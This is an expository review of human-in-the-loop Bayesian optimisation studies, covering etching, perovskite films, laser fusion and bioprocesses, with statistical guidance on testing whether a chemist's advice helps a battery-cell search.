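In *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, Savage and del Rio Chanona tested their method with simulated experts. In each round, the software offers the expert the design with the highest acquisition value and three others that also score well but differ from it and from each other. The expert chooses one of the four to test. One simulated expert always picked the best design and another always picked the worst. The rest picked the best with a set probability and otherwise chose at random.

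Savage and del Rio Chanona ran these experts on 50 random objectives for each number of inputs. The rates given earlier come from the runs with two inputs. Without noise, an expert had to choose correctly 75 per cent of the time to beat plain Bayesian optimisation. When the noise had a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the objective's range, an expert needed only 25 per cent correct choices, the rate of random choice, to match plain Bayesian optimisation. At 10 per cent noise, random choice did better than plain Bayesian optimisation.

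These percentages may understate how often the experts were right. If the random pick could also be the best design, the expert labelled 75 per cent was right 81 per cent of the time, and the one labelled 25 per cent was right 44 per cent of the time.

Noise lowers the standard the expert has to meet because it makes the surrogate's top-ranked design less reliable. Suppose two designs on the menu differ in value by 1. If the errors in the surrogate's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5, its top-ranked design is the better one 92 per cent of the time, and choosing by coin toss instead loses 0.42 in value on average. If the standard deviation is 2, the top-ranked design is better only 64 per cent of the time, and the coin toss loses 0.14. Random choices also spread the tests more widely, which can help when noise has made the surrogate inaccurate.

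Savage and del Rio Chanona suggest a different reason, that an expert can separate signal from noise. This might be true of people, but it can't explain why random choice did so well. Random choice may have done well partly because the plain search was a weak comparison. Under noise, the plain search used an approximate acquisition function that assigns no value to testing a design again, although a repeat is sometimes the best use of a noisy test.

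The 75 per cent figure also depends on the objective. Random choice beat the plain search on the two-input Ackley function, even without noise. The perfect expert's lead over the plain search shrank as the number of inputs increased. Offering six designs instead of three generally sped up the search but made an adversarial expert slightly more harmful.

The comparison therefore needs a fifth search, which uses the same method but replaces the chemist's answers with random ones. If the search with the chemist's answers beats plain Bayesian optimisation but does no better than the search with random answers, the laboratory should keep using the method without consulting the chemist.

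### Checking the expert as results arrive

Once the real search is running, the laboratory can check the chemist with Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the tested cells by the chemist's predictions, which it recorded before the tests, and again by their measured lifetimes. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of cell $i$ and none of the $n$ cells tie, the correlation is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

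It is 1 if the two orders agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here is an example with eight cells.

| Chemist's rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rank | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Squared difference | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 24, so the correlation is 1 − 144/504 = 0.71. This is not significant at the 5 per cent level, because with eight pairs the correlation must exceed about 0.74. The threshold falls to about 0.65 with ten pairs and 0.45 with twenty.

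Even a good chemist may miss the threshold. If the true rank correlation is 0.7, a test on eight cells will be significant only about four times in ten. The laboratory should also decide in advance when to check the correlation, for example after 8, 16 and 24 cells, because checking every week makes a high value more likely to appear by chance.

A high correlation between the chemist's scores and the results doesn't prove that the scores add anything to the surrogate. To find out, the laboratory can subtract the surrogate's prediction from each result and correlate the difference with the chemist's score. A clearly positive correlation suggests that the scores add information.

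### Cells the chemist picked are poor evidence

The check can badly underrate the chemist if the laboratory tested the cells because the chemist liked them. Suppose the chemist's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with lifetime across all recipes, and both are normally distributed. Among the tenth of recipes that the chemist likes best, the correlation is only 0.37, because their scores differ little. Eight cells from that group would pass the 0.74 threshold about one time in nine.

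The distortion can be worse when the search combines the chemist's score with the surrogate's. The laboratory then tests a recipe the chemist dislikes only if the surrogate predicts an excellent result, so the tested recipes with low scores from the chemist tend to turn out well. Suppose the surrogate's predictions have a correlation of 0.7 with lifetime, the chemist's scores are unrelated to either, and the laboratory tests recipes from the top tenth by the sum of the two standardised scores. Among those cells, the chemist's scores have a correlation of about −0.43 with lifetime. The laboratory might wrongly conclude that the chemist ranks recipes backwards.

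The starting cells avoid this problem if the laboratory picks them at random or spreads them evenly over the space. The chemist can score them in a few minutes before they are tested. Later in the search, the laboratory can add one random recipe from each quarter of the chemist's ranking. With eight starting cells, this makes 12 independently chosen pairs. The check should use only these pairs, for which the threshold is about 0.59. Four extra cells are a significant expense in a search with 30 tests, but they also train the surrogate, and one of them might reveal a good recipe that the chemist had scored too low.

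### Trials with people and with stand-ins

In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) had engineers compete with algorithms to design a step in chip-making. In *More trustworthy Bayesian optimization of materials properties*, Tiihonen, Filstroff and colleagues (2022) used a researcher's judgement to spot spoiled samples of a solar-cell material. Savage and del Rio Chanona also tried their menu on students. One study from 2026 deals with laser fusion, and another, *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development*, deals with growing cells that make medicines.

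| Study | Who gave the feedback | Objective | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanarik and colleagues | Real: six engineers, three novices | Simulated plasma etch, 11 settings | One per person, 100 per algorithm |
| Savage and del Rio Chanona | Real: six postgraduate students | Simulated reactor (5 inputs) and bioprocess (8 inputs) | 32 rounds each, against 32 plain runs |
| Tiihonen and colleagues | Simulated from one researcher's grades | Model of earlier film tests, 3 ingredients | 25 runs of 100 rounds |
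| Fusion study | Real: two physicists labelled pairs, two experts chose tests | Simulated energy yield, 5 inputs | 5 runs of 10 tests |
| Bioprocess study | Simulated | Simulated cell culture, 8 inputs | 5 runs of 30 rounds |

All five studies tested designs on a computer, including the three that involved real people. Real people also gave the answers in the battery studies by Xu and colleagues and by Adachi and colleagues, and in the student test by Huang and colleagues.

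### Engineers first, algorithm last

In the etching game, players had to find a recipe, or set of settings, that cut a deep, narrow hole to six specifications. Testing a recipe cost $1,000, and each batch cost another $1,000. Only about one random recipe in 35,000 met the target. The best engineer met it for $105,000, and the senior engineers spent roughly half as much as the juniors for the same progress.

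Three versions of Bayesian optimisation ran 100 times each without help and beat the best engineer in 13 of the 300 runs. Each run was handicapped by starting with 32 random recipes. If those counted as one batch, they cost $33,000 before the algorithm chose its first recipe.

Kanarik and colleagues then gave the algorithms the best engineer's data up to one of five handover points, along with narrower ranges for the settings. With the earliest handover, the total cost was lower than the engineer's in only 20 to 43 per cent of runs. With a late handover, the engineer had already spent too much on slow progress. At the best handover point, between these extremes, the algorithm that used a Gaussian process had a median total cost of $52,000, half of what the engineer spent alone.

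The engineers quickly got close to the target but struggled to meet all six specifications at once. In 95 per cent of their recipes they changed only one or two settings, which may have slowed them near the end, when the settings interact.

Much of the benefit may have come from the narrower ranges. The authors estimate that random sampling within those ranges would beat the engineer 13 per cent of the time, while the best of the three algorithms managed 11 per cent in the full space. A laboratory can ask for such ranges in a few minutes, but it will miss the best recipe if the ranges exclude it.

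The $52,000 figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is. It is the best result from 15 combinations of algorithm and handover point, all using data from the best of six engineers, and it excludes the engineer's time. A laboratory would have to choose its handover point without knowing what an earlier or later one would cost.

A comparison with many more people found a similar pattern. Adesiji and colleagues describe an experiment by Shields and colleagues in which 50 chemists and plain Bayesian optimisation each searched existing data for the best conditions for a chemical reaction. The chemists' yields were 15 per cent higher than the optimiser's in the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the optimiser's average had overtaken the chemists'. Within 50 experiments the optimiser found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

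### Students choosing from a menu

The six students in Savage and del Rio Chanona's trial did better on average than plain Bayesian optimisation on both problems, though their lead on the reactor problem shrank as the search went on. However, the students could also choose up to eight starting designs, which the plain search could not. On the bioprocess problem, much of their advantage came from those designs, which followed simple rules such as keeping the light constant. Giving the plain search the same starting designs would have separated their effect from that of the students' choices during the search. The trial also had no comparison search that made those choices at random, although the simulations had shown that random choices could match the plain search.

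The students' comments point to a flaw that did not appear in the simulations. One student chose a design they expected to fail, because the software would otherwise keep proposing it. A menu should let the expert reject a design for a few rounds without having to test it.

### Catching a measurement that is wrong

Tiihonen and colleagues asked the expert to judge samples rather than predict results. They were optimising the stability of perovskite films, which the laboratory measured by how much the films changed colour under heat, damp and light. In one region of the recipe space, some films had separated into different materials and turned yellow before the test. Their colour changed little afterwards, so they appeared almost as stable as the best films.

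One of the researchers graded photographs of 56 fresh films without knowing their recipes, and a model fitted to those grades then supplied grades in place of a person. The software multiplied the acquisition function by the estimated probability that a sample would be good, and requested grades for about 5 per cent of samples. After 15 rounds, this search was closer to the best recipe than plain Bayesian optimisation was after 100. *More Robust Bayesian Optimization of Materials with Humans in the Loop* (Tiihonen, Filstroff and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up in which the software requested grades for 7 per cent of samples. Only 2 per cent of the samples came from the bad region, compared with 25 per cent without grading.

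The usual comparison would not have shown this benefit. Measured stability was about the same with and without the grades, because the false optimum scored nearly as well as the real one. The rank correlation would even have counted against the grader, who marked down films with good measurements. Independent calculations of whether the ingredients stay mixed supported the grades by identifying the same region as unstable. A laboratory whose chemist disagrees with a result should therefore examine the cell before trusting the chemist less.

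The grades in the simulation came from one person and had no random error, so the study provides little evidence about how a tired or inconsistent grader would do.

### The fusion and bioprocess studies

In the fusion study, physicists helped search for the laser pulse shape that gives the most energy. With their help, the search found the optimum in 4 tests, while the other methods took 9. That is a 56 per cent saving, although the paper reports 44. One of the other methods used the same kind of surrogate without an expert, so the surrogate alone doesn't explain the difference.

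The evidence is still limited. Real experts took part in only five runs, all on one test problem. If the same two experts chose the tests in every run, what they learned in one could have helped them in the next. The study also did not include a search by the experts alone. On the other problems, simulated experts who were right 75 per cent of the time usually did better than those who guessed, but this only confirms that correct answers help.

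The bioprocess study used four simulated experts, who chose from recipes that offered the best trade-offs between predicted yield and uncertainty. The first always picked the most uncertain recipe, the second picked the one with the highest prediction, the third picked the one with the best true value, and the fourth picked the one with the worst true value. The paper's abstract reports that the third expert improved on plain Bayesian optimisation, but its supporting information describes the two as comparable.

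Comparable performance is plausible even when the expert has perfect knowledge. This expert could choose only from the recipes the software offered, and always chose the one with the best immediate result, even if testing another would have improved the surrogate more. The adversarial expert's runs also had poor results, but their surrogates had identified good recipes that nobody tested. A laboratory that suspects its expert misled the search should use its last one or two tests on the recipes its surrogate predicts will perform best before judging the whole run a failure.

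### When to reduce trust or stop asking

Before the search begins, the laboratory should write down what would make it trust the chemist less. A short run of wrong advice is weak evidence against the chemist, because an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time has a 31 per cent chance of being wrong three times in a row at some point in 20 tests.

These signs are better reasons to reduce trust:

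- After a dozen independently chosen cells, the rank correlation is close to zero or negative.
- The chemist keeps recommending a region where several valid tests have fallen well below their predictions.
- A randomly chosen recipe that the chemist rated near the bottom turns out to be among the best. The laboratory should then test more recipes like it.
- The chemist gives different answers to the same question, and the differences are as large as those between the recipes.

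If the correlation is strongly negative, the laboratory should first check that nobody has entered the scores upside down.

Even if the chemist has been right so far, more questions are a waste of time once the answers stop changing which recipe the software picks, or once the remaining candidates are too similar for the chemist to tell apart. In the etching game, the engineers' slow progress near the target was the signal to hand over to the algorithm. After the handover, the chemist should still check any cell with a surprising result, because the software can't distinguish a bad recipe from a leaking seal.
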